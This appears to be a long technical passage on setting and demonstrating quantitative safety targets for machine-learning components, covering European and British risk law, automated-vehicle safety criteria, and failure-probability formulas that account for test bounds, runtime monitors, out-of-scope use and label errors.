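For machinery, Regulation 2023/1230 replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Under both, manufacturers must first eliminate risks or reduce them "as far as possible" through safe design, then add protective measures, and finally tell users about the risks that remain. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every safety objective, the machine must come as close as possible. The new regulation adds requirements for machines whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. For example, their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space. Neither text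 sets a limit on the probability of failure, so a target claim would be the manufacturer's own addition.

Regulation 2017/745 on medical devices, which has applied since May 2021, contains the provision most similar to Article 9. Manufacturers must reduce risks "as far as possible" and ensure that the residual risk, for each hazard and overall, is acceptable. The legislators defined "as far as possible" to mean "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio", and the remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to patients.

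Suppose a program that looks for tumours in scans could miss fewer of them if its manufacturer lowered the threshold for raising an alarm. At some point the extra false alarms would send so many healthy people for biopsies that patients as a whole would be worse off. The manufacturer may stop lowering the threshold there. The definition does not mention the manufacturer's costs.

### Whether "feasible" leaves room for cost

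The main legal uncertainty for the practicability claim in Europe is whether a provider may refuse a measure because it costs too much. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible". If "technically feasible" in European law means roughly what he meant by "physically possible", a provider could satisfy the British test of gross disproportion and still break that law.

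The strict reading has a precedent in medical devices. According to an annex to the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for such devices, the directives then in force required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without taking economic considerations into account. The annex contrasted this with the international standard's ALARP concept, which allowed economic considerations.

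Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argued against such a reading of the AI Act in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023). The Commission's draft of Article 9 then used the words "as far as possible", a criterion they called unworkable, especially if interpreted narrowly. They thought it would produce neither proportionate regulation nor trustworthy AI. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which required the residual risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable, because reasonableness would let providers weigh costs against benefits. They also wanted regulators to give detailed guidance and affected people to have a say, so that companies would not decide alone what was reasonable.

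The final text partly supports both readings. The legislators adopted "technically feasible" but left out "reasonably" before "judged". The word "technically" favours the strict reading, since an expensive measure can still be technically feasible. However, Article 9(3) limits the whole article to risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, and Article 9(4) refers to "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures. In 2007 the European Court of Justice also dismissed the Commission's complaint that SFAIRP gave British employers too much latitude under the EU's directive on safety at work. That case concerned employers' duties, so it does not settle what a product's maker must do.

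The strict reading is especially hard to apply to learned components. In its 2001 document, HSE describes a similar criterion, under which everyone must use state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances, and objects that furniture makers would have to keep their factories as clean as those that make medicines. With machine learning, even the state of the art has no clear stopping point. A developer can nearly always collect more images, train a larger model or run several models together, and each step may remove a few more errors. Under the strict reading, a provider would have to continue making such improvements until the curve on the Fraunhofer group's graph was flat. For this reason, Fraser and Bello y Villarino have the stronger practical argument, although a court might still prefer the plain meaning of "technically".

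Until a court decides, a developer who sells in both markets can reduce the uncertainty by recording why it rejected each measure. British and European assessors should both accept that a measure was rejected because it does not work or would make the system less safe or less useful overall. Rejecting a measure only because of its cost relies on the British test of gross disproportion, and this is the part of the practicability claim that might fail in Europe.

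| Regime | Practicability duty | Numerical limit | How the two relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British workplace law, including AI at work | Reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable | Guidelines for annual risk of death: 1 in 1,000 for workers, 1 in 10,000 for the public | The duty continues below the limits |
| British nuclear sites | The same | Two levels for each measure, such as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 per year for death in a radiation accident; legal dose limits | Below the lower level, inspectors stop seeking improvements but the duty remains |
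| British spaceflight | Take all reasonable steps to make risk ALARP | Draft limits based on HSE's and those of other launching countries | The regulator judges both; a tolerable risk is acceptable only if it is ALARP |
| US nuclear sites, as proposed in July 2026 | None for radiation doses below the limits | Legal dose limits | The limits stand alone |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Reduce risk "in as far as technically feasible" | None; providers set thresholds before testing | Residual risk must also be acceptable |
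| EU machinery rules | Reduce risk "as far as possible", given the state of the art | None | A target claim is voluntary |
| EU medical device rules | Reduce risk "as far as possible" without worsening the benefit-risk ratio | None | Residual risk must also be acceptable when weighed against benefits |

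## Setting the numerical target

Article 9 of the AI Act leaves providers to set their own thresholds, and the Fraunhofer group's structure also needs someone to supply N. That person has to choose a limit for the whole system, such as one collision per million hours, and then work out how often the learned component can fail without the system exceeding that limit.

### Three criteria for the whole system

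Under minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), a technical system may add only slightly to the rate at which people already die. In the version European railway engineers use, the baseline is the death rate of children between 5 and 15, the lowest of any age group, which the engineers assume to be 2 per 10,000 per year. A single system may add about a twentieth of this, or 1 death per 100,000 people per year.

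MEM gives a figure even for a new kind of system, and it protects people who gain nothing from the system, but it is very strict. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman puts deaths on American roads at about 40,000 a year, or roughly 12 per 100,000 people. If self-driving cars replaced every human driver and prevented nine in ten of those deaths, they would still slightly exceed the MEM limit. A regulator who applied MEM strictly would have to ban them and leave the far more dangerous human drivers on the road.

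The French criterion *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. "Globally" means that a system may be worse than its predecessor in one respect if it is better enough in another. The criterion works well for systems such as a new metro line, because older lines have accident records, and the standard rises as each generation improves. But many learned components, such as one that reads factory workers' gestures, have no technical predecessor.

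Positive risk balance requires a new system to cause less harm than the human activity it replaces. A German government ethics commission proposed this for automated driving in 2017, and the German car industry adopted it. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) reports that it was attracting more attention than the older criteria. People readily understand the comparison, and its target is often easier to meet. On American roads, MEM would allow about 3,400 deaths a year, while a positive risk balance would allow any number below 40,000.

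The criterion does not specify how much safer the new system must be. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes how widely opinions differ. Kalra and Groves argued in 2017 for deploying self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers. Liu and colleagues found in 2018 that people might tolerate self-driving cars that were four or five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. The laxest of these limits permits ninety times as much risk as the strictest.

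### Which humans, in which cars

The average for human drivers includes drunk, tired and distracted ones, so software that only matches the average is less safe than a sober, attentive driver. British law sets a higher standard. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (*Statement of safety principles*) requires the transport secretary to publish principles intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, a government research summary, describes this standard as one the law already uses for human drivers.

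The Department for Transport set out draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The law commissions had earlier considered three standards: a careful and competent driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer overall than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed beyond that. The department chose the careful and competent driver as its standard. It found no agreed definition of a higher standard and thought that requiring a higher standard would delay the safety benefits.

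It also considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British trials are too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term, crash rates vary by type of road, and some local police records are unreliable. The draft instead describes how a careful and competent driver behaves, for example by anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, in which the model driver is someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

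A developer making a target claim under the British rules therefore has to derive the number. The draft says that any human data used for comparison should come from similar places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Suppose that drivers on suitable roads cause 10 crashes per million miles, and that drunk, distracted or speeding drivers cause 4 of them. The developer must subtract both those 4 crashes and the miles those drivers covered. If they drove a tenth of the total, the remaining drivers caused 6 crashes in 900,000 miles, or 6.7 per million. The police record crashes, but nobody records how far people drive while distracted, so the target depends partly on a guess.

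The roads and cars also have to match. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A robotaxi is usually a new car with modern safety features, while the average American car in their example is 12 years old. They describe a "risk subsidy", in which automatic emergency braking makes a self-driving car safer than the average car even though its software drives worse than a person would in the same vehicle. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off. By the same reasoning, the developers of the factory robot should compare it with a forklift that has equally good brakes and sensors.

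### Which harms, and to whom

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examines what regulators mean by a safe automated vehicle. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping and a 2022 EU regulation both treat a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than in a carefully and competently driven car. Neither defines risk, and the UN text leaves open whether to compare crashes, traffic offences or disruption to traffic. The German rules contradict themselves. One provision requires vehicles to be about as safe as human drivers, another requires them to be safer, and others, read literally, forbid any danger to life.

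The choice of which harms to count matters because a count of injuries can miss real dangers. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, but no one had definitively shown that any of them injured a person. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, use such cases to argue for a broader definition of safety. Nolte and colleagues agree that harm can include more than injury, but reply that existing definitions of risk already allow for this and that the proposed new terms mainly move the complexity elsewhere. Under either view, a developer could include blocked fire engines among the harms that a target claim counts.

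Companies may also prefer to count only crashes caused by their software. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet of robotaxis that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, perhaps because the robotaxis brake unexpectedly. The driver behind is to blame each time, so counting only at-fault crashes would hide the problem. Koopman and Widen want automated vehicles to do better than human drivers on both at-fault crashes and total crashes.

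Koopman and Widen's main objection to net-risk measures is that a better average can hide greater danger to one group. In one of Koopman's hypothetical cases, robotaxi passengers never die but pedestrian deaths triple, from about 7,500 a year to 22,500. Total deaths would still fall by more than two-fifths, but pedestrians, including those too poor to ride in a robotaxi, would bear the extra risk. Koopman and Widen therefore regard a positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. Koopman proposes separate constraints, one of which is that risk must not increase substantially for any identifiable group of road users. Good performance on one constraint would not compensate for failure on another.

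Kalra and Groves take the opposing view, that regulators should not hold back a beneficial technology because it is imperfect. If regulators block a car that would save thousands of lives because it slightly endangers one group, the people it would have saved die. Koopman and Widen accept that avoiding such transfers of risk may limit the technology's safety benefit, but they think the public would insist on avoiding them anyway. That is a prediction about what the public would accept, and it does not show that allowing the transfer would be wrong.

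The best evidence so far suggests that developers can sometimes avoid the conflict. The British consultation cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo covering 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. The figures come from one company's cars in a few places, and they do not establish how the cars compare on deaths. Pedestrians and cyclists are two of the groups that Koopman and Widen consider vulnerable, but the figures do not cover others, such as children, road workers and people with restricted mobility.

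One of Koopman's other constraints is more doubtful. He would not let robotaxis increase the total risk of travel by attracting passengers from buses and trains or by encouraging extra journeys. A reader replied that extra journeys have value, which society should weigh against the added danger. The developer of a single component could hardly do this, so it is a matter for transport policy.

A developer can address the objection to net risk and still use numerical targets by setting a separate limit for each group that might be worse off. The British draft includes a similar principle, that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Separate limits require more testing, because each one needs enough test cases from the group it protects.

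### Where the rules stand in late 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News (2026) reported that automated vehicles would have to match or exceed a competent human driver, and that manufacturers would have to show this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The rules are not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. An official quoted by CTV News in *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* expected it to take effect in January 2027.

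The UN rules also leave the meaning of "competent and careful" largely to manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a British proposal of May 2026 that each manufacturer explain how it applied the concept, either by modelling a reference driver or by describing behaviour. The forum received a guidance document in November, but according to GlobalAutoRegs, a working group still plans to discuss the assessment of competent and careful drivers on 7 to 11 December.

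In Britain, the consultation on the draft principles closed on 9 September. The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) reports that the final version will go to Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers, reports that the full regulatory framework is due in late 2027. For now, developers have an agreed description of the human driver to compare their systems with, but no official number.

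### From the system to the component

Suppose the makers of the factory robot set its limit by comparing it with forklift drivers. In similar factories, drivers hit a person once every 500,000 hours on average, and careful drivers once every million hours. The makers choose careful drivers as the standard, so the robot may hit a person at most once every million hours.

To turn this into a limit for the component that reads gestures, they need two more numbers. The robot meets 10 people an hour, and 1 misreading in 100 ends in a collision, because the person usually steps aside or another safeguard stops the robot. If p is the probability of a misreading in any one encounter, the robot causes 10 × p × 1/100 collisions per hour. Setting this equal to the limit gives

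p = (1/1,000,000) ÷ (10 × 1/100) = 1/100,000

The component may therefore misread at most one encounter in 100,000. This value of N applies to all encounters. If the makers count only encounters with people who are not giving way, which were one in ten in the earlier example, the same limit becomes one in 10,000.

The calculation also assigns the robot's entire collision allowance to the gesture component. Collisions can have other causes, such as brake failure, and if the makers reserve half of the allowance for these, the component's limit falls to 1 in 200,000.

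The number with the least support is usually the 1 in 100 chance that a misreading leads to a collision. The makers can count how many people the robot meets, but they may have little evidence for this figure.

| Share of misreadings that end in a collision | Limit for the component | Collisions per million hours if the component errs once in 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
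| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |
| All | 1 in 10,000,000 | 100 |

If the true probability is ten times the estimate, it adds more expected collisions than it would remove if it were a tenth of the estimate. Suppose the makers consider 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 equally likely. The middle value is 1 in 100, but the expected number of collisions depends on the average, which is 3.7 in 100. To keep expected collisions within the limit, the component may err only once in about 370,000 encounters.

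The makers can replace the guess with evidence by staging misreadings, using a dummy or a well-protected volunteer. About 300 staged misreadings without a collision would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 misreadings lead to one. But the staged cases must resemble the real ones. Poor lighting may cause the component to misread a gesture and also prevent the worker from seeing the robot coming, so misreadings in the dark could be much more dangerous than those in a bright test hall.

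An overall limit can also hide the unequal risks that Koopman and Widen describe. Suppose that one worker in ten wears thick gloves, and that the component misreads 1 in 20,000 encounters with these workers and 1 in 180,000 with everyone else. The overall rate is 1 in 100,000, so the component meets its limit, but a worker in gloves faces nine times the risk of the others.

### Choosing the confidence level

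Developers choose the confidence level separately from the target. The confidence level limits the chance that a component that fails too often will pass its test by luck. That chance is at most 1 in 20 at 95% confidence and at most 1 in 10,000 at 99.99%, the level in the robot example.

The Fraunhofer group suggests basing the confidence level on how critical the component is. The number of attempts also matters, because a team that tests twenty slightly unsafe versions at 95% confidence should expect about one of them to pass. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.99% takes only about three times as many error-free test encounters, whereas making the target ten times stricter takes ten times as many.

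However, high confidence in the component does not guarantee high confidence in the robot. If the makers are 99.99% confident of the component's error rate but only 95% confident that fewer than 1 misreading in 100 ends in a collision, they can claim only about 95% confidence that the robot meets its collision limit. More testing of the component would hardly raise that figure, so they would do better to stage more misreadings and see how many end in collisions.

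## Calculating the failure probability of a learned component

Once a learned component has a failure probability limit and a confidence level, its developers have to show that it meets the limit at that confidence level. Most earlier argument structures used test results for this and dealt with everything else in words. Kläs and colleagues argued in 2022 that developers may then have to abandon a system that is safe enough because the calculation leaves out its runtime monitor, or may overestimate a system's safety because the calculation leaves out use outside the target application scope or faults in the test data. Their paper therefore combines test results, scope, monitors and label errors in one formula.

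The worked example is again the stop-sign recogniser, whose scope is public streets in Germany. A miss without a warning counts as a dangerous failure, and its probability must be at most 0.002 at 99.99% confidence. The developers have 100,000 test images, each showing a stop sign.

### What the test alone can show

Suppose first that the car never leaves the scope, there is no monitor and every label is correct. The probability of a dangerous failure is then the recogniser's miss rate. The developers estimate this rate from a sample, which may understate it by chance.

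To allow for luck, the developers calculate a one-sided binomial bound. They imagine a recogniser with some higher miss rate and ask how often it would do at least as well as theirs did. If the imagined rate is only slightly above the observed one, it would do so nearly half the time. As the imagined rate rises, such a good result becomes less likely, and the bound is the rate at which its probability has fallen to 1 in 10,000. For k misses in n independent images, the bound is the value of p that solves

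Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.0001

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k and each term is the probability of exactly i misses. The bound is one-sided because the developers only need to rule out rates that are too high.

The requirement of fewer than 149 misses comes from this calculation. A recogniser with a true miss rate of 0.002 would miss 149 or fewer of the 100,000 signs in slightly less than one in 10,000 tests, so an exact calculation would also allow 149 misses.

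The margin depends heavily on the size of the test. About 4,600 images would be enough if the recogniser missed none. With 10,000 images, it could miss only 5, or 0.05%. With a million, it could miss about 1,835, or 0.18%. A small test can therefore support the target claim only for a recogniser that is much better than the target.

### Uses outside the scope

In practice, some cars will leave the scope. A driver may cross into France, the German authorities may change the design of the sign, or streets may come to look different over the years. The developers cannot test the recogniser on a representative sample of everything outside its scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, which is that it fails every time. If t is the bound from the test and o is the share of uses outside the scope, the probability of a dangerous failure is at most

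t · (1 − o) + o

If o is 0.0005, or 1 use in 2,000, the developers need t ≤ (0.002 − 0.0005) ÷ (1 − 0.0005), which is about 0.0015. This lowers the permitted number of misses from 149 to 106.

Assuming that every such use fails is very pessimistic for some cases, since French stop signs look much like German ones. It also makes the result extremely sensitive to o. If 1 use in 500 were outside the scope, that alone would use up the whole allowance, and even a recogniser that never missed a German sign would fail to meet the target.

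The developers also cannot get o from statistics alone. They may have records of where earlier cars went and how often sign designs changed, but someone must still judge whether future drivers will behave like past ones and what else might change. Kläs and colleagues therefore let experts make the estimate and ask them to be pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence level. This is hard to do at 99.99%, because nobody has a record of 10,000 comparable expert estimates to show how pessimistic the experts need to be. A quarter of the allowance in the example depends on such a judgement. The share of uses outside the scope is also likely to grow with time, so the developers have to say which date their estimate is for.

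### Credit for a runtime monitor

When a runtime monitor flags a doubtful output, the car can slow down, switch to a simpler but proven algorithm or ask the driver to take over. Only unflagged misses count against the target, so if the monitor catches some of the misses, the recogniser can miss more often and still meet the target.

The developers estimate the monitor's catch rate by running it on a representative sample of the recogniser's failures. In the example, the recogniser fails on about 200 of the 100,000 images and the monitor flags 85 of those failures, or 42.5%. Luck may have helped the monitor too, so the developers use a lower bound, which at 99.99% confidence is about 30%. If m is this bound, the formula becomes

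t · (1 − o − m) + o

The limit on t rises from 0.0015 to 0.0015 ÷ (1 − 0.0005 − 0.30), or about 0.0021, and the recogniser may miss 161 signs.

The formula should credit the monitor only for uses inside the scope, so the first term should be t · (1 − o) · (1 − m). The published version understates the failure probability by t · o · m, which is about 3 in 10 million here. The error would matter only if the car left its scope often.

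The confidence level is a slightly larger problem. The developers rely on two bounds, one for the recogniser and one for the monitor, and each has up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong can reach 2 in 10,000, so the combined result holds with only 99.98% confidence, although Kläs and colleagues keep the 99.99% label. Developers can correct this by calculating each bound at 99.995% confidence, which lowers the permitted number of misses by only two or three in the simplest case. It is less clear how to include the expert's estimate of o, which has no measured error rate.

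The monitor's safety benefit also depends on how the rest of the car responds to a warning. A monitor that flagged every image would catch every miss and meet any target, but it would make the car useless. The formula has no term for false alarms, so the developers must control those separately. The car may also have no safe way to respond to a warning. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car on a highway, which cannot pause its perception while the camera images are unfamiliar. If a flagged miss still ends in a crash, the developers must include it in the calculation for the whole car, because the component's target leaves it out.

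### The recogniser with 200 misses

The monitor is tested on 200 of the recogniser's failures. If the recogniser misses 200 signs in 100,000, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 0.0026. That is above the limit of 0.0021, and also above 0.0025, the most lenient limit that Kläs and colleagues reach in their example, so the recogniser itself could not meet the target.

A better recogniser would pass, but it would provide fewer failures for testing its monitor. If the monitor caught 21 of only 50 failures, the observed catch rate would be almost the same, at 42%, but the lower bound would fall from 30% to about 18%. The developers would have to collect many more images to find enough failures.

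They can avoid much of this by testing the recogniser and monitor together and counting only the misses that the monitor does not flag. The example has 200 − 85 = 115 of these, giving an upper bound of about 0.0016. The two-step calculation multiplies pessimistic estimates for the recogniser and the monitor, giving about 0.0026 × 0.70, or 0.0018. With the location check described below, a joint test could allow up to 127 unflagged misses, so the 200 misses that failed the two-step calculation would pass. The joint test also needs only one statistical bound and avoids the mistake in the formula. However, any change to either part makes its result out of date, and it does not show an assessor what each part contributes, as separate estimates do.

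*Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) similarly proposes counting an output as correct if the system reports that it is uncertain, and showing by testing that the error rate among the remaining inputs is below the threshold. This rate is a fraction of accepted inputs rather than all inputs. If the monitor flagged 20,000 of the 100,000 images, the 115 unflagged misses would be 0.14% of the accepted images but 0.12% of all images. The first figure measures how reliable an output is when there is no warning, while the second is the one to compare with a target set per stop sign.

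*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) also seeks a statistical guarantee for a model and its runtime monitor together. It leaves the combined formula to future work and says that practical methods for tight guarantees are missing.

### Which out-of-scope detectors earn credit

A car can also check whether it is still inside its scope. Kläs and colleagues suppose that half of the out-of-scope uses happen because the car is outside Germany, and that its satellite positioning detects 99% of these. The check therefore catches 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 of all out-of-scope uses. If g is this share, the last term of the formula falls from o = 0.0005 to o · (1 − g), or about 0.00025. The limit on t relaxes to about 0.0025, and the recogniser may miss up to 192 signs.

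Kläs and colleagues do not give the same credit to more general detectors, which compare each new input with the training or test data and flag anything that looks too different. Developers can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm, because they have a representative sample of in-scope inputs, but they have no such sample of out-of-scope inputs and so cannot measure what share of those it would catch. A detector that flags 99% of snowy images in a test may still fail to flag a newly designed sign. Kläs and colleagues recommend these detectors as a last line of defence that may catch what the developers overlooked, but think it questionable to quantify their effect.

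Cheng and colleagues give another reason for the distinction. If a system's scope is the city of Munich, a standard image-based detector is unlikely to distinguish Munich from another German city, though a positioning system could easily do so. If developers want an image-based detector to enforce the scope, Cheng and colleagues advise defining it by visible features, such as weather or types of pedestrian.

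An input can also be unfamiliar but in scope. Hodge, Paterson and Habli's review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's scope, but a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images is in scope and still hard to recognise. In the stop-sign formula, the Chinese sign belongs to o and the rare European sign to t.

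Recognising unfamiliar inputs is also different from recognising errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every image from outside the training distribution and accepted all others. Across 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs, this detector still missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most cases, because models also make mistakes on familiar images. Developers therefore need to estimate m from actual failures, not from how well a detector spots unfamiliar inputs.

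In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) classify monitors in the same way and test three kinds on runway detection during landing: those that check the operating conditions, those that reject inputs unlike the training data, and those that look for abnormal behaviour in the model itself. The location check in the stop-sign example is of the first kind and receives credit through g. The general novelty detectors to which Kläs and colleagues refuse credit are of the second kind. A monitor of the third kind can receive credit through m.

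Their refusal may be too strict for some products. Cheng and colleagues suggest collecting data from cars that already carry the sensors for a driver-assistance feature. Owners drive these cars in all kinds of conditions, including many that would be outside the scope of a later automated version. A year of such data would give the developers a sample of real out-of-scope inputs from which to estimate a detector's catch rate. The sample would not include conditions that arose later, such as a new sign design, so the developers could claim credit only for the kinds of out-of-scope condition that the fleet had already encountered.

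### Errors in the labels

The calculation so far assumes that the test labels are correct. If a person overlooked a stop sign while labelling an image, and the recogniser overlooks it too, the test records a correct answer where there was a dangerous failure. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst again. They treat every label error as hiding a failure and add the share of wrong labels, w, to the result:

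t + w ≤ 0.002

With w = 0.001, the limit on t is 0.001, and the permitted number of misses falls from 149 to 64. One wrong label in a thousand therefore has a larger effect than all the out-of-scope uses.

The assumption is harsh but reasonable, because images that are hard for people to label, such as those with a dirty or half-hidden sign, are often hard for the recogniser too, so the two kinds of error will tend to coincide. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) also reports that larger models learned to reproduce systematic labelling mistakes more closely than smaller ones did. On the mislabelled images, the larger models therefore scored better against the original labels and worse against corrected ones.

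If the test set contains only images labelled as showing a stop sign, it omits any sign that the labellers overlooked, and developers would not find that sign by checking the 100,000 labels. The formula still gives a valid bound, provided that w is the share of all real stop signs that have no label. To measure w, the developers have to search the images left out of the test set.

In street scenes, missing labels are more common than labels that name the wrong type of object. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four well-known image collections, including two recorded from cars, Cityscapes and KITTI. They counted only objects that were at least 40 pixels high and whose type people largely agreed on. Missing labels equalled 3.6% of the original labels in Cityscapes and 2.4% in KITTI, while labels with the wrong type amounted to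 0.1% and 1.2%. These figures cover all the labelled kinds of object, and stop signs may be easier to notice than most, but the rates of missing labels are at least twelve times the whole allowance of 0.2%.

#### Why cleaning the data is not enough

Kläs and colleagues reject the alternative of arguing that the labels have been cleaned as far as is reasonably practicable and then treating the remaining errors as negligible. They judge, from experience with data science projects and discussions with practitioners, that reaching a negligible error rate would usually cost far more than is reasonable. Even if developers have done all that is reasonably practicable, the labels could still contain more errors than the target allows.

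*An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components*, a later poster by Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, supports this with the results of Northcutt and colleagues, who estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% in ten popular test sets. Only MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was below 0.2%, at 0.15%. The highest rate was 10.12%, for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. However, the makers of these research collections had no duty to clean them as far as was reasonably practicable, so the figures do not show what a determined safety team could achieve.

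The relabelling by Penquitt and colleagues is better evidence, because they tried hard to find every object. People searched each image three times for overlooked objects, and at least 11 people judged the type of each one. Experts then examined a sample of the results. The relabelling reduced the share of visible objects without a label from 11.1% to 3.8% in Cityscapes and from 41.5% to 11.6% in KITTI. These figures include tiny and distant objects that a car may not need to recognise, so the relevant error rate could be much lower. But the remaining errors were not negligible, which supports the decision to measure them.

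Label errors are also hard to measure. Kläs and colleagues suggest comparing the answers of several labellers, but this works poorly if they all overlook the same difficult signs. To show at 99.99% confidence that fewer than 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, an auditor would have to check about 9,200 labels without finding an error. The example assumes w = 0.001 and does not include the uncertainty in that value.

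#### Combining label errors with a monitor

The 2022 paper simply subtracts 0.001 from each of its earlier limits, so that 0.0021 becomes 0.0011 and 0.0025 becomes 0.0015. This gives the monitor credit for catching 30% of the failures that the label errors hide. The developers have no evidence for that, because they never recognised these cases as failures and so never checked whether the monitor flagged them. The formula on the poster corrects the problem by adding the label errors separately:

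t · (1 − o − m) + o · (1 − g) + w · (1 − o)

With the same inputs, the limits become 0.0007 without the location check and 0.0011 with it. A recogniser with all the protective measures can then miss at most 70 signs, compared with 106 under the 2022 calculation.

| What the calculation includes | Limit on the tested bound | Most misses allowed in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.0020 | 149 |
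| Plus 0.0005 of uses outside the scope | 0.0015 | 106 |
| Plus a monitor credited with catching 30% of misses | 0.0021 | 161 |
| Plus a location check | 0.0025 | 192 |
| Plus label errors of 0.001, as calculated in 2022 | 0.0015 | 106 |
| The same, using the poster's formula | 0.0011 | 70 |
| Test results and label errors only | 0.0010 | 64 |

#### A less pessimistic correction

Developers who know how the labelling errors are distributed need not assume that every one hides a failure. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed such a method for language models whose answers another model grades. People label a small sample, which shows how often the grader recognises a real failure (r) and how often it marks a good answer as a failure (f). If the permitted failure rate is α, the grader should report failures at a rate of

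f + (r − f) · α

when the model is exactly at the limit. For α = 0.002, r = 0.9 and f = 0.001, this is about 0.0028. The method then lowers the threshold to allow for chance in both samples, so that an unsafe model rarely passes.

The paper's main demonstration uses a permitted failure rate of 25%, a confidence level of 95% and 100 human-labelled answers. At the stop-sign target, 100 labelled images would usually contain no failures, so the developers could not estimate r. They would need many thousands of carefully checked images before this method could replace the pessimistic sum.

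### Extensions and applications since 2022

Kläs and colleagues planned to try the whole structure on several real applications and to extend the formula to biased and incomplete data. Their later papers mostly develop individual parts of the structure, especially the runtime monitor. The group developed a monitor called the uncertainty wrapper, which surrounds an existing model and estimates how likely each output is to be wrong, using factors that experts can inspect, such as the weather. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) describes how to choose these factors and build wrappers for medical models.

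*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares the wrapper with conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The wrapper gave more reliable estimates for single answers, and combining the two methods gave the best sets. Both methods come with probabilistic guarantees, but guarantees of this kind do not supply m. A wrapper may correctly estimate a 1% error rate for a group of images, but how many of the failures it flags depends on where the developers set the warning threshold, so they still have to count the failures it catches.

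A car's camera also captures the same sign in many successive frames, but the stop-sign formula treats each image as a separate case. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) extends the wrapper to sequences of frames. It evaluates overconfidence, where the wrapper's uncertainty estimate is lower than the observed error rate, separately from underconfidence. Only overconfidence is dangerous, because underconfidence just leads to unnecessary warnings.

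#### Driverless freight trains

The most complete calculation for a whole function comes from outside the group. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) analysed obstacle detection for driverless freight trains at speeds up to 120 km/h. The target is less than one false report of a clear track per 10 million hours. They conclude from published performance data that a single neural network cannot meet this target, and that estimating the error rate simply by counting errors would take far too many images.

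Their design pairs a neural network with conventional image processing and reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. Three such pairs feed into a voting stage. To test the neural network, they divide the images it recognises as obstacles into classes and draw images from a large database until every class has appeared. If many images fit none of the classes, the developers retrain the network. They calculate that this design's hazard rate is below the limit, even with cameras as the only sensors.

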